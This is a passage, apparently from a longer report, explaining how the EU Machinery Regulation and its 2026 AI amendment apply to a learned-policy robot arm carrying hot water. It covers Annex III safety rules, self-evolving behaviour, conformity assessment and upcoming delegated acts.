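The European Union's new law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires every manufacturer to assess risks and reduce them in a fixed order. The manufacturer must first eliminate hazards or minimise risks through the design, then add protective measures against the remaining risks, and finally warn users about any that are still left. For our arm, that means considering a lid or cooler water before any check of its movements.

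Annex III contains the detailed safety requirements, and several bear directly on the mug:

| Requirement | Consequence for our arm |
|---|---|
| Errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations | A wrong movement must not scald anyone |
| The machine must not drop or eject anything it holds, even if the power fails | The gripper has to keep hold of the mug without power |
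| An emergency stop must be as quick as possible without creating additional risks | The hardest braking may be wrong if it spills the water |
| The manufacturer must take steps against injury from very hot materials | The scald counts, even if the arm touches nobody |

The requirement on logic errors is perhaps the best legal argument for checking a learned policy's actions. Such a policy will sometimes choose a wrong movement, and training cannot eliminate these errors, so something outside the policy has to prevent them from hurting anyone. The regulation leaves the choice of safeguard open, so it could be a fence, a lid, a runtime monitor or a pre-action check. If the state of the art does not allow a machine to meet an objective fully, the regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close as possible.

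### Extra rules for self-evolving behaviour

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III adds rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must meet three conditions:

1. They must not cause the machine to perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space.
2. They must allow recording of data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year.
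3. They must make it possible to correct the machine at all times in order to maintain its safety.

The first condition comes closest to a rule about individual actions. Software can enforce a movement space fairly easily by rejecting any chunk that would take the arm outside it. A defined task is harder to enforce, especially if the manufacturer defines it broadly. A plan check can compare each instruction with a definition such as "carry closed containers between these two benches", but almost any instruction would fit "help in the kitchen", including one involving the bleach and the limescale remover.

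The records could help investigators learn why a check allowed a harmful movement. But under the regulation, their only purpose is to let a manufacturer demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. They won't automatically improve the public injury statistics, which rarely identify the software that moved the robot.

Where relevant, the same kind of machine must also communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, such as "what it is going to do and why". A hierarchical system can display its current subtask, but the manufacturer of a purely monolithic policy would need to add something to display. Even clear messages would be of limited use for individual chunks, because a person cannot read and object to a new message every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

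The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". An arm that keeps learning on the job clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a policy whose parameters stay fixed after training does, because its behaviour varies with the scene but does not evolve in the ordinary sense. Manufacturers who assume that the extra rules don't apply to fixed policies are taking a legal risk. The general rule on logic errors applies whether or not the policy keeps learning.

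### When an outside body has to assess the machine

Manufacturers can assess the conformity of most machines themselves. The regulation requires an outside body to assess a short list of categories, including safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The list also includes machines with such systems built in, but the outside body has to assess only those systems.

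This gives manufacturers a reason to keep learning out of the safety functions. If our arm has a learned policy but relies on a conventional shield to protect people, the shield does not put the arm in these categories, whereas a world model that judges whether a pour is safe and continues to learn probably does. The rule makes sense for collisions, where conventional shields work well. For pouring, it could discourage the only kind of check that can predict where the water goes, although it is also reasonable to require an outside assessment before trusting such a check.

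When the Commission decides whether to add a category to this list or remove one, it must consider how severe the harm would be, "including the degree of reversibility". Under the regulation, reversibility therefore helps determine which types of machine need stricter assessment before sale, but not which of a robot's actions need more checking.

A company that sells a checker separately may also have to comply. The regulation counts software as a safety component if it has a safety function, is put on the market separately, would endanger people if it failed, and is not needed for the machine to work. A plan checker sold as an add-on to protect people seems to meet these conditions.

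A later digital change, such as new software, counts as a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. An owner who installs a different policy on our arm could meet all three conditions and take on a manufacturer's duties for the modified machine. A planned update from the original manufacturer would not count, even if it changed the arm's behaviour just as much.

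The regulation does not cover machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, which may exempt some experimental robot arms. It also excludes household appliances covered by the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment, so some domestic robots may fall under those rules instead.

### The 2026 amendment on AI

Until July 2026, a robot with an AI safety component was subject to two overlapping laws, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. That month the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 to reduce the overlap. Under the new regulation, the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted in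 a law. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, describes the aim as reorganising the obligations without eliminating them. The dates that matter to a robot manufacturer are now these:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 September 2026 | ISO 10218:2025 becomes a harmonised standard under the old directive |
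| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies, and the directive and its list of standards lapse |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for the new AI requirements in Annex III to apply |

For up to eighteen months after January 2027, the Machinery Regulation may apply without the additional AI requirements, but its own rules on logic errors and self-evolving behaviour will already be binding. Manufacturers of high-risk systems can rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act until there are equivalent standards for machinery. EUROGIP noted in August that the Machinery Regulation had no harmonised standards on AI yet.

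The delegated acts will cover only AI systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk because they are safety components of a machine or are machines themselves. The amended AI Act defines a safety component more broadly than the Machinery Regulation does, and includes parts whose malfunction endangers people or property. A policy controlling an arm that carries near-boiling water past someone could fit that definition even if the policy has no safety function. But high-risk status also depends on whether the product needs an outside assessment, so an arm whose only learned part is its policy may still not qualify.

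The AI Act requirements that the Commission has to carry over include risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. These requirements suit software better than moving machines. For example, human oversight includes letting a person interrupt the system, which works well for a program that sorts job applications but may come too late to stop a moving robot arm from causing harm. EUROGIP expects the reform's effect to depend on what the delegated acts contain and how far they adapt the requirements to machinery. The Commission could use these acts to require that a robot confirm it has a safe fallback before it starts a movement that could cause irreversible harm, but the amendment does not require this.
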